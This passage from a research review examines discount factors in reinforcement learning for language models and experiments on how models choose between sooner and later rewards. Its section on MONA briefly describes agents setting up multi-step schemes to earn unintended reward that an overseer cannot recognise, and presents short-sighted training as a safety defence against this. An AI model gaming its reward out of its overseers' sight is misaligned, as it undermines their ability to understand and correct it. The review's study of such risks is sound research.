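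Length can also affect GRPO because its original formula averages over the tokens in each answer, so a token in a 5,000-token answer has a hundredth of the influence of a token in a 50-token one. But this averaging does not penalise delay, because it reduces the influence of early and late tokens within an answer equally.

Some methods use "discount" in a different sense. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (Chawla, Salvi and Baidya, 2026) multiplies each token's update by a weight that falls as the model's uncertainty accumulates over the answer. The weight is therefore highest at the start and lowest near the reward, whereas γ would do the reverse. This weighting made little difference to accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model finished at 84.6 per cent with ordinary GRPO and 84.8 per cent with the weighting.

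### Adding a discount over tokens

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, reintroduce discounting to shorten answers. In their version of GRPO, a correct answer with K tokens of reasoning earns γ^K instead of 1. They prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best available policy is still as accurate as possible and has the shortest reasoning among equally accurate policies.

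How close γ must be to 1 depends on the task. Suppose a model can answer correctly 90 per cent of the time using 200 tokens, or 88 per cent of the time using 100. With γ = 0.9999, the longer method has a discounted value of 0.882 and the shorter one 0.871, so the model should use the longer method. With γ = 0.999, the values are 0.737 and 0.796, so it should use the shorter method despite its lower accuracy.

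The table gives their results on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

| Model and test | Accuracy without and with discounting | Average tokens without and with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% and 91.1% | 218 and 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% and 81.1% | 125 and 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% and 64.6% | 491 and 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% and 24.8% | 328 and 258 |

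Discounting made answers 13 to 22 per cent shorter at practically the same accuracy. However, Ayoub and colleagues reported the value of γ that gave the shortest answers among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. When they varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values kept shortening the answers but could also reduce accuracy.

Two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, also wrote shorter answers on four other maths tests. Phi-4 used 33 to 43 per cent fewer tokens. Its accuracy rose from 51 to 61 per cent on AMC 2023 and fell from 36.9 to 35.7 per cent on another test.

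Ayoub and colleagues applied the discount only to the reasoning. When they applied it to the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes omitted formatting that the automatic checker needed or left zeros out of long numbers.

This discounting is a deliberate preference for rewards that arrive after fewer tokens. Because the discount is exponential, the objective still gives the model no reason to reverse a preference.

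GRPO's scaling can make the pressure to be brief stronger than γ suggests. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and contain 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens of reasoning. With γ = 0.9999 the rewards differ by only 3 per cent, but dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives the shortest answer an advantage of 1.35 and the longest −1.34. With γ = 0.999, the figures are 1.39 and −1.30. So on problems that the model already gets right, the push towards shorter answers hardly depends on γ. The choice of γ matters more when a group contains both right and wrong answers. (This follows from the formula if no other rewards are involved; it is not a result that Ayoub and colleagues report.)

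### Abandoned lines of reasoning

Discounting did much more harm in an experiment by Yeo and colleagues. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned to write long reasoning by imitating a stronger model. They then trained it with PPO, using a reward based on correctness and a penalty for repetition, each with its own γ. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they lowered γ for correctness and kept it at 0.99 for repetition.

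| γ for correctness | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

With γ = 0.99, the model did worse on all four tests after training than before. The discount's half-life at this setting is 69 tokens, far shorter than the 16,384 tokens the model could write in the tests.

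The model also used the word "alternatively" more often, which Yeo and colleagues counted as a sign of switching to another approach, and it quickly gave up on approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. They suggest that only the tokens shortly before a correct answer received much reward, so the model undervalued the intermediate steps. They call this short-term thinking and compare it to failures of delayed gratification.

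Dropping an approach that looks unpromising may be sensible, because a model learns something from every line it writes. It would show time inconsistency only if the model had planned to finish the approach and abandoned it without learning anything new. Yeo and colleagues didn't test for this, and their exponential discount gives no reason to expect it.

The word count can't establish whether this is even impatience. The model may have learned to prefer approaches that finish soon, or training may have taught it very little about the early part of its reasoning, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps only 0.004 per cent of its weight.

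The weak signal would help explain why discounting did so little damage in Ayoub and colleagues' experiments. There, every token in an answer shared the same reduced reward, so early tokens got as much credit as late ones. Yeo and colleagues instead made each token's credit depend on its distance from the end. The answers in the two studies also differed greatly in length.

### A fading trace without a discount

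PPO can weaken a late reward's effect on earlier tokens even with γ = 1, because generalised advantage estimation multiplies an unpredicted reward by λ for each token of delay. Reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens, and Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, point out that with the common setting of λ = 0.95, the weight after 100 tokens is 0.95^100, or about 0.006.

Two papers from ByteDance changed λ for this reason. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* trains the value function with λ = 1, so that each estimate moves directly towards the final reward, but keeps a lower λ for the policy. Removing the decay from the policy too lowered accuracy. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a Qwen2.5 32B model got 41.3 per cent right with a policy λ of 0.95 and 41.9 per cent with 0.99, but only 29.4 per cent with λ = 1. Noise from long traces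 probably caused the drop.

Yue and colleagues also let the policy's λ depend on the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l).

This gives a λ of 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The same base model then scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 45 without the length adjustment, 33 without the separate λ for the value function, and 5 with plain PPO.

However, almost none of the reward reaches the first token directly. Its weight there is about e^(−20), or two billionths, whatever the length of the answer. The adjustment spreads the reward over the same proportion of every answer, and the value function has to provide the training signal for the earlier tokens.

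Because λ now depends on length, the decay is no longer a single exponential. Suppose the value function predicts nothing and, 1,000 tokens into an answer, the model can finish in 100 more tokens for 1 unit of reward or in 200 more for 2 units. The weighted rewards are then 0.160 and 0.069, so training favours the quick finish. At the first token, the weights on the two rewards are almost equal, so training favours the 2 units. In theory, this is the same preference reversal that pigeons show, with γ = 1. It is unlikely to matter in practice, because the signal at the first token is far too weak to teach the model anything, and Yue and colleagues train the value function beforehand to make useful predictions.

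Plain PPO also produced behaviour that closely resembled impatience. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and less accurate, although γ was 1 and the checker ignored length. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* traces this to the value function, which was initialised from a reward model. The reward model had been trained to score only finished answers, and it gave unfinished ones low scores. The predicted value therefore rose as an answer went on, and this rise was wrongly credited to early tokens, which favoured short answers. The collapse disappeared when the value function was first trained on the starting model's own answers. The short answers therefore came from an estimation error, but an observer who measured only their length could easily have attributed them to a low γ.

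### Discounting over turns

An agent that uses tools works in turns that may each contain hundreds of tokens, and a designer can discount by the turn instead of by the token. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests in simulated apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm earlier and switching off all other alarms. After every turn, software checks how much of the request the agent has completed and rewards any progress.

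When Ma and colleagues discounted the return from each turn by γ = 0.95, the agents took fewer turns but failed more of the hard tasks. Agents trained with γ = 1 did better at all three model sizes. GiGPO, an earlier method that uses γ = 0.95 by default, completed 57 per cent of one set of test tasks with the largest model, against 75 per cent for undiscounted GRPO. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to the discount. At γ = 0.95, success 30 turns away is worth about a fifth of its full value, so an agent that skips long tasks may be doing what its objective rewards, which is again a time-consistent form of impatience.

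A steep discount doesn't always make an agent short-sighted. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that writes programs for graphics processors and improves them over several turns. Each program is scored, and each turn is credited with its own program's score plus the discounted scores of later ones. Without credit for later programs, training didn't reward poor early attempts that led to good programs. Of the versions tested, summing the scores with γ = 0.4 gave the best results over eight turns, even though the first attempts were worse. At γ = 0.4, a score three turns later keeps 6 per cent of its weight, but each attempt still gets credit for the next one, which gets credit for the one after that. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) also discounts by the turn and reports that the choice of γ is crucial.

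*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares agents trained by reinforcement learning over many turns with the models they started from, step by step and in identical situations. The trained agents chose no better on average and slightly worse early in the task. Their advantage appeared later, and it shrank or reversed when they had only a few turns. If training had made them impatient, one would expect them to do relatively well with so few turns.

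### Length limits, greedy choices and long tasks

Designers who want shorter answers usually change the reward and leave γ at 1. Yang and colleagues describe several such changes. ThinkPrune gives no reward to an answer that exceeds a length limit, and lowers the limit in stages. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts a penalty that grows once an answer passes a length threshold.

These rules work like the deadlines discussed earlier, so a model that stops in time to avoid a penalty isn't inconsistent. The penalty could still confound a front-end delay test. An extra 500 tokens carry no penalty well below the threshold and a large one above it, so adding the same delay to both options might switch the choice from the longer option to the shorter one, the opposite of the switch seen in pigeons.

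Language-model agents can also seem short-sighted because they explore too little. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models 50 presses to collect as much reward as they could from a set of buttons whose average rewards differed. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried only 40 per cent of them and the two larger ones tried 65 per cent. After about ten presses, the models had mostly settled on the best button they had found, even though an untried one might have been better.

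An impatient agent would also explore too little, because exploring costs something now and pays off later. But other results point to different causes. The smallest model tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if it paid badly. The models also often failed to act on their own reasoning: 87 per cent of their explanations were correct, yet when the explanation was correct they still chose the greedy action 64 per cent of the time. Every button paid immediately, so the task never offered a choice between an early and a late reward. It shows poor exploration and can't show a preference reversal. Reinforcement learning made the models explore more, though still less than they should have. (An experimenter who suspected impatience could vary the number of presses, since a patient agent should explore more when it has longer to benefit.)

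Failure on long tasks is also weak evidence of impatience. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined school maths problems into chains, where each answer supplied a number for the next problem. A Qwen2.5 3B model solved 82.8 per cent of single problems. If its errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5 per cent of two-problem chains, but it solved 35.1 per cent. The task offered no smaller reward for stopping early, so a preference for early reward can't explain the shortfall. Motwani and colleagues think that long chains need extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

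Training with a single reward at the end of each chain helped, as long as the chains started short and grew longer. Accuracy on two-problem chains rose to 58.5 per cent. Training only on five-problem chains didn't improve performance on long chains, because the model rarely earned a reward.

### Short-sighted training on purpose

Some researchers want agents to be short-sighted for safety reasons. An agent that plans over many steps may find a way to earn reward that its designers didn't intend and can't recognise from any single step. *MONA* (2025) proposes training the agent only on the immediate consequences of each action. To keep the agent useful, an overseer also rewards actions that seem likely to help later. The agent then has no incentive to set up a long scheme that the overseer doesn't understand, because the reward it eventually earns never counts towards the earlier steps.

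This amounts to discounting with γ = 0 from one step to the next, the most extreme impatience possible. But the behaviour need not look impatient, because the overseer can foresee an action's distant benefits and approve it for them.

An agent trained on a human overseer's approval might learn the overseer's inconsistencies. Suppose the overseer approves of waiting for a larger reward when both rewards are distant, but approves of taking the smaller one when it is immediate. The agent would learn the same reversal, even though its own objective does not discount hyperbolically. This possibility follows from the method in *MONA*, though the paper concerns a different problem. The same could happen in ordinary training on human ratings if the raters judge such choices inconsistently.

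### Tokens are not days

A discount over tokens does not determine how a model chooses between money today and money next year. Suppose a model must answer "A" for $100 today or "B" for $120 in a year. Either answer takes one token, and in training the reward would arrive immediately afterwards. With γ = 0.99 per token, both answers would be discounted by the same amount, because the year is only described in the question and does not delay the reward. The model would learn to choose whichever answer earned more reward, so if raters preferred patient answers, it would learn to choose B at any value of γ.

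A per-token discount factor of γ = 0.99 is implausibly steep when converted into time and applied to money. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a reward loses half its value in about 1.4 seconds. At that rate, the model would place almost no value on money arriving in a few minutes, let alone next year.

One kind of delay could still affect the other. A model trained to finish its reasoning quickly might learn to favour quick results in general, including when someone asks about money. A model trained with γ = 1 could also give impatient answers about money because it learned them from human text. The mathematics of discounting can't establish whether either happens.

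None of the experiments described in this section trained a language model on delayed rewards and then gave it a front-end delay test. A simple version would train copies of a model as tool-using agents, some with γ = 1 per turn and some with γ = 0.95, and then offer them a choice between 1 unit of reward now and 1.2 units four turns later. The copies with γ = 1 should wait. The copies with γ = 0.95 should take the single unit, because the larger reward is worth 0.98 to them, and they should still take it when both rewards are ten turns further away (0.60 against 0.59). If they switched to the larger reward, something other than the discount factor would have to be the cause. Asking the same copies to choose between dollar amounts delayed by different numbers of days, before and after training, would show whether a discount over turns affects how they answer questions about calendar time.

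## What language models choose between sooner and later rewards

Researchers have been asking language models to choose between sums of money paid at different dates since at least 2024, using questions first written for people. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early work. Goli and Singh tested whether the language of the question, such as German or Mandarin, affected the answer. Ross, Kim and Lo compared models' choices with people's and tried several ways of prompting. Deng and colleagues had two models bargain with each other and concluded that such negotiators "have some kind of internal discount factors". The models in those studies are now obsolete, so the numerical results matter less than the methods, which later researchers extended.

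In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the delayed sum that a model would choose as often as the $1,000. If that sum is $1,250 for a two-year delay, money two years away has a weight of 1,000/1,250, or 0.8. The weights for all the delays form a discount curve, to which they fitted an exponential and a hyperbola.

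A hyperbola closely fitted the curve for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, while an exponential fitted it poorly. Across the other models, hyperbolic fits improved with size and exponential fits got worse. But Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the trend only describes models that discounted consistently. The experiment couldn't have detected a preference reversal, even in models that a hyperbola fitted well, because the sooner option was always $1,000 now.

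They also found that larger models have more coherent preferences. When the largest models chose between pairs of described outcomes, they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. This is compatible with hyperbolic discounting, which can change an agent's ranking of outcomes over time but doesn't make the ranking inconsistent at any one moment.

### Does a hyperbola put great weight on the future?

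Mazeika and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting "implies these models place considerable weight on future value". Whether it does depends on how steep the hyperbola is. The table gives the weight of a delayed reward under three curves, with k and γ per month.

| Discount function | After 1 month | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
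| Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.55 |

The two hyperbolas have the same formula, but one gives money five years away almost forty times as much weight as the other. Any hyperbola eventually rises above any exponential with γ below 1, but the steep hyperbola here takes more than 53 years to overtake the exponential, and by then both weights are below 0.2 per cent.

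If anything, the poor exponential fit suggests that GPT-4o discounted steeply in this test. Curves that fall only a little over five years look much alike. If GPT-4o had required 5 per cent a year (k = 0.05 per year), some exponential would have stayed within 0.006 of its hyperbola throughout the 60 months. Even if a five-year delay had halved a reward's value, the best exponential would have missed by only about 0.03. So if the exponential was clearly wrong, GPT-4o probably gave money five years away less than half its immediate value. (This is an inference from the two formulas and not a measured value.)

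### Interest rates at four delays

Fish and colleagues asked 16 models to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time. For each delay, they found the annual interest rate that best explained each model's choices. An exponential discounter would have the same rate at every delay, while a hyperbolic discounter's rate would fall as the delay grew.

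They also gave each model a reliability score, which is 1 if the model always switches to the later sum at exactly one amount and lower if its choices are scattered.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 8.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 0.88 |
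| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
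| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0.94 |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 0.88 |

The discount rate falls between one month and one year for 14 of the 16 models, but then rises between one year and five years for 11 of those 14. It falls at every step only for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting predicts a fall followed by a rise. If the rise came from a single discount function, that function would produce preference reversals in the opposite direction to the pigeons', as half-learned values do.

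The rate also falls too abruptly at first to fit a hyperbola. A hyperbola that matched GPT-4o's 12.7 per cent at one month would give about 12 per cent at one year, but the measured rate is 5.7 per cent. The difference in money is small: GPT-4o required about $1 extra to wait a month for $100, whereas its one-year rate would imply about $0.50.

Fish and colleagues suggest that a high one-month rate may reflect the trouble of collecting money later, and mention hyperbolic discounting as an alternative. The first explanation fits Gemini 3 Pro Preview's results quite well. If the model charged a flat $1 for any wait, plus 11 per cent a year, its rates would be roughly 23, 13, 12 and 11 per cent, compared with the measured 24.8, 12.4, 12.0 and 9.0. The flat charge would also make the model's choice switch in a front-end delay test, because it would apply to both rewards once both were delayed.

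GPT-5, the most reliable of the 16 models, has almost the same discount rate at every delay. An exponential predicts a constant rate, but a hyperbola with k = 0.054 per year fits the data about as well, because its predicted rates fall only from 5.4 to 4.8 per cent. At such low rates, five years is too short to distinguish the two curves.

In a separate test, Fish and colleagues told the models which interest rate the user wanted, and the 15 models tested chose correctly at least 94 per cent of the time. So weak arithmetic doesn't explain why the rates they use when given none vary with the delay. The user's name also has little effect. When they tried 36 names on six models, the choice of model accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the rates.

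GPT-4o looks more patient here than in Mazeika and colleagues' test. At a rate of 6 per cent a year, a reward delayed by five years keeps about three quarters of its value. The two tests used different amounts and wording, which may explain the difference. A model choosing for a user may also follow the norms of financial advice.

### One questionnaire, two measures of patience

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 questions, each offering a sum today or a larger sum after some days. The answers together indicate a value of k, which averages about 0.013 per day for people without a drug addiction and 0.025 for people addicted to heroin. Two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, had values of 0.0025 and 0.0016, and a Claude and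 a Gemini model also had 0.0016. The models therefore seemed to discount five to eight times less steeply than people without a drug addiction.

That is patient only by comparison. At k = 0.0016 per day, $100 today is worth as much as $158 in a year, but most of the models in *EconEvals* would have waited a year for less than $110.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then looked for each Qwen model's switching point directly. They kept the smaller sum and the delay from each question and varied the larger sum, up to 20 times the smaller one, until the answer changed. They did this both when the model answered immediately and when it wrote out its reasoning first. The table gives the median k and, in brackets, the number of questions for which they found a switching point.

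| Model | Standard questionnaire | Search, immediate answer | Search, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.018 (26 of 27) | 0.037 (10 of 27) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.057 (8 of 27) | 0.046 (12 of 27) |

By this measure, both models are more impatient than people. The medians are rough because they leave out every question without a switching point, but the difference from the questionnaire results is large enough to matter. The reliability of a claim that a model discounts less than people do therefore depends on the procedure used to measure discounting.

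Written reasoning had opposite effects on the two models. It made Qwen3-4B choose the immediate money almost regardless of the alternative. In one case, the model chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and its stated reason was that money today is useful for immediate needs. When the later amount was $85, the reason given was inflation. Reasoning made switching points somewhat more common in Qwen3-8B. That model's most patient answers came when the prompt told it to answer as a person addicted to heroin. It then chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions, often on the grounds that delaying gratification would help with recovery. It once chose $54 in 117 days over the same amount today.

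The reasoning was a poor predictor of the choice. For one question, Qwen3-4B wrote nearly identical arguments for taking $47 today when the later reward was $924 and when it was $925, but it chose the $47 in the first case and the later reward in the second.

### Reasoning models, prompts and deadlines

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also tested Qwen3-4B, with reasoning switched on. They varied the gap between a sooner and a later payment and the premium for waiting (the percentage by which the later payment was larger), then estimated how the chance of waiting depended on each. By these estimates, Qwen3-4B required a smaller premium for a longer gap, the opposite of what people do. Qwen3-8B, like people, required a larger premium for a longer gap, though it discounted short delays only weakly. The same reasoning models had made close to ideal choices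 between a certain sum and a gamble, with Qwen3-4B almost always taking the option with the higher expected value. Being good at one kind of economic choice evidently doesn't carry over to choices about delay.

A prompt can also change how patient a model appears. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much a model's choices change between a prompt that stresses the future and one that stresses the present. The reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards under the future-oriented prompt, but they adjusted only partly to the identity or location of the person they were choosing for. Models that reasoned correctly about time orientation also favoured the future when they chose for themselves as AI decision-makers. The discounting a model shows under a single prompt may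 therefore be an effect of that prompt.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a deadline. They gave each of 30 models 960 prompts offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline by which the outcome had to count. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose it in 95 to 100 per cent of these cases. Most of the open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer chose it less than half the time.

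For one version of Qwen3-4B, the figure was almost exactly 50 per cent because the model nearly always picked whichever option came first. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeeded by a crude rule, taking the early money whenever the deadline was under ten years. But that rule is correct here, because the later money takes ten years to arrive.

This test measures whether a model can use a deadline, and a patient agent should take the $20,000 too. Its most useful finding for research on discounting is that the order of the options strongly affected the choice. With no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later money 94 per cent of the time when it was listed second and 17 per cent when it was listed first. The average of 55 per cent mostly reflects position rather than mild patience. In a front-end delay test, an experimenter who didn't balance the order could easily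 mistake its effect for a preference reversal.

### The marshmallow test, one minute at a time

All these experiments use a single question about future money. In a classic Stanford study, children could eat a treat at once or wait for a better one, and they could stop waiting at any moment. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted this study for language models. At each of 20 steps, the prompt gave the number of simulated minutes that had passed, and the agent answered "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned 2 points.

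The test covered 84,540 runs with models from eight families. About 6 per cent of the agents ate at the first opportunity, and about 17 per cent ate at some point. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku rarely ate at any step. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B ate mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small were also prone to eating late in the run.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to offering a choice that unfolds over time, but discounting explains only part of the result. An agent with any fixed discount function should eat at the first step or not at all, because the marshmallow is always worth 1 while the 2 points gain value as they get closer. An agent that is willing to wait 20 steps should therefore be even more willing to wait ten. A hyperbolic agent waits to the end if its k is below 0.05 per step, and an exponential agent does so if its γ is above about 0.97.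 Either kind of discounting can explain the agents that ate at once, but not an agent that waited twelve minutes and then ate.

The late failures could be little more than chance. Bogdanov and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers partly random, and each run gave the model up to 20 opportunities to fail. A constant probability of eating of about 0.6 per cent at each step after the first would account for all the later eating, but it wouldn't explain why some models fail more often near the end.

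The marshmallow is available throughout, unlike the pigeons' small reward, so there is no earlier moment when both rewards are distant. An experimenter could add one by asking the agent, some steps before the marshmallow appears, whether to remove the option of eating it. This would be equivalent to Rachlin and Green's commitment key.

Most of the impatience came from the roles the prompts assigned. At each step, the odds of eating were almost nine times as high for agents told to act as a child as for agents told to act as an adult. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), a companion study that tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, found that 12.5 per cent of agents ate at the first step and 76 per cent waited to the end. Nearly every agent waited when both the age and the instructions about liking or craving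 sweets were removed.

Requiring agents to question themselves before answering raised the odds of eating at each step by 42 per cent in the Gemini study and by 10 per cent across the eight families. Manakina and colleagues suggest that the extra deliberation may draw attention to the temptation. Together with Qwen3-4B's refusal of $620, this is some evidence that more written reasoning doesn't reliably make a model more patient.

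### Human text, interest rates or training

Language models learn from human writing, and some of their answers about delay look like imitation. In the marshmallow test, agents that ate early mostly wrote about desire, while those that ate late wrote more about tiredness and the pros and cons of waiting. Models don't get tired of waiting, and Bogdanov and colleagues think the models have most likely learned how people describe self-control, though tiredness is also a more natural excuse later in the task. Qwen3-8B's mentions of recovery seem to come from writing about addiction, since real heroin users were less patient than other people.

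Imitation could also explain why larger models' choices fit a hyperbola better, if larger models reproduce human answers more accurately. But imitation should then also reproduce how steeply people discount, and on the standard questionnaire the models were several times more patient than people.

Knowledge of finance explains the low rates better. Most of the newer models in *EconEvals* required about 4 to 7 per cent a year, which resembles an ordinary return on savings or investments. Knowledge of finance can also explain hyperbolic discounting. If a model calculates a fair later payment using simple interest at an annual rate k, it requires $1,000 × (1 + kt) in t years instead of $1,000 now. The weight on the later payment is then 1/(1 + kt), which is the hyperbolic formula, whereas compound interest gives exponential discounting.

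So a hyperbolic curve might just reflect an arithmetic shortcut. Whether the shortcut causes reversals depends on the date from which the model counts interest. Suppose a model using 5 per cent simple interest must choose between $1,000 and $1,045 a year later. If the $1,000 is available now, it takes that. If both payments are ten years further off and the model counts interest from today, they are worth $667 and $674 today, so it switches to the later one. If it counts interest only over the year between the payments, it takes the $1,000 both times. Questions in which the sooner payment is always immediate can't distinguish these two methods.

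A model's training data may also have included discussions of the 27-question instrument, which is a published test, and the model may have learned from them that patient answers indicate self-control. This would fit the results for the Qwen models, which appeared patient on the original questions and impatient once Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the amounts. But the new amounts also made the questions stranger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

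Developers could have introduced the patience later, when they trained the models to be helpful. A trainer who rates financial advice will probably prefer an answer that compares interest rates over one that just takes the earlier payment. Fish and colleagues found that newer models answer more reliably, which training could explain, but newer models also differ in size and in the text they learned from. Mazeika and colleagues showed that further training can change stated preferences. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73 to 91 per cent. However, they trained it on examples, without reinforcement learning, and they weren't trying to change its discounting.

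To find out what reinforcement learning contributes, researchers need to compare the same model immediately before and after it. Both copies learned from the same earlier text, including any interest rates and psychology papers in it. If the earlier copy already shows preference reversals, reinforcement learning didn't create them. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI changed the text, the size and every stage of training between them.

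None of the studies described here makes that comparison. The closest is part of the deadline test, in which Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 that Alibaba had trained differently after the initial stage. The original Qwen3-4B chose the later money more often as the deadline moved from six months to ten years, even when it would arrive too late. A version trained specifically to answer without reasoning didn't show this gradual pattern and, for deadlines of one to five years, picked whichever option came first. Later training therefore affected how the model handled time, but both versions had been through such training, and the test didn't measure discounting.

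### A test that is still missing

None of the results above comes from a front-end delay test. The sooner reward was always immediate in the work by Mazeika and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues, and in the 27-question instrument. The deadline test delayed both rewards, but the sooner one was always six months away and the later one ten years away. Tak and colleagues define a separate date for the sooner reward, but their analysis uses only the gap between the two dates, so it would miss any effect of moving both dates equally.

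The *EconEvals* rates do suggest a suitable pair for GPT-4o. At those rates, GPT-4o should take $100 now over $103 in six months, because it requires about $103.20 to wait. If a single discount function explains its answers, it should require less to wait the second six months, about $2.50 on $100. It should then prefer $103 in a year to $100 in six months. Only later amounts between about $102.50 and $103.20 should produce this reversal, so an experimenter would have to repeat each question many times and balance the order of the options.

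Asking a model the same questions before and after reinforcement learning would address both gaps. Before reinforcement learning, a model tends to continue the text instead of answering, so the experimenter should compare the probabilities it assigns to the two answers. Unfamiliar amounts and invented currencies would reduce the influence of experiments described in the training data. Developers usually train with γ = 1, so a reversal that appeared only after reinforcement learning would more likely come from the answers that raters or automatic checkers rewarded than from a discount in the objective. Training one copy on maths problems and another on ratings of advice would help to identify the source.
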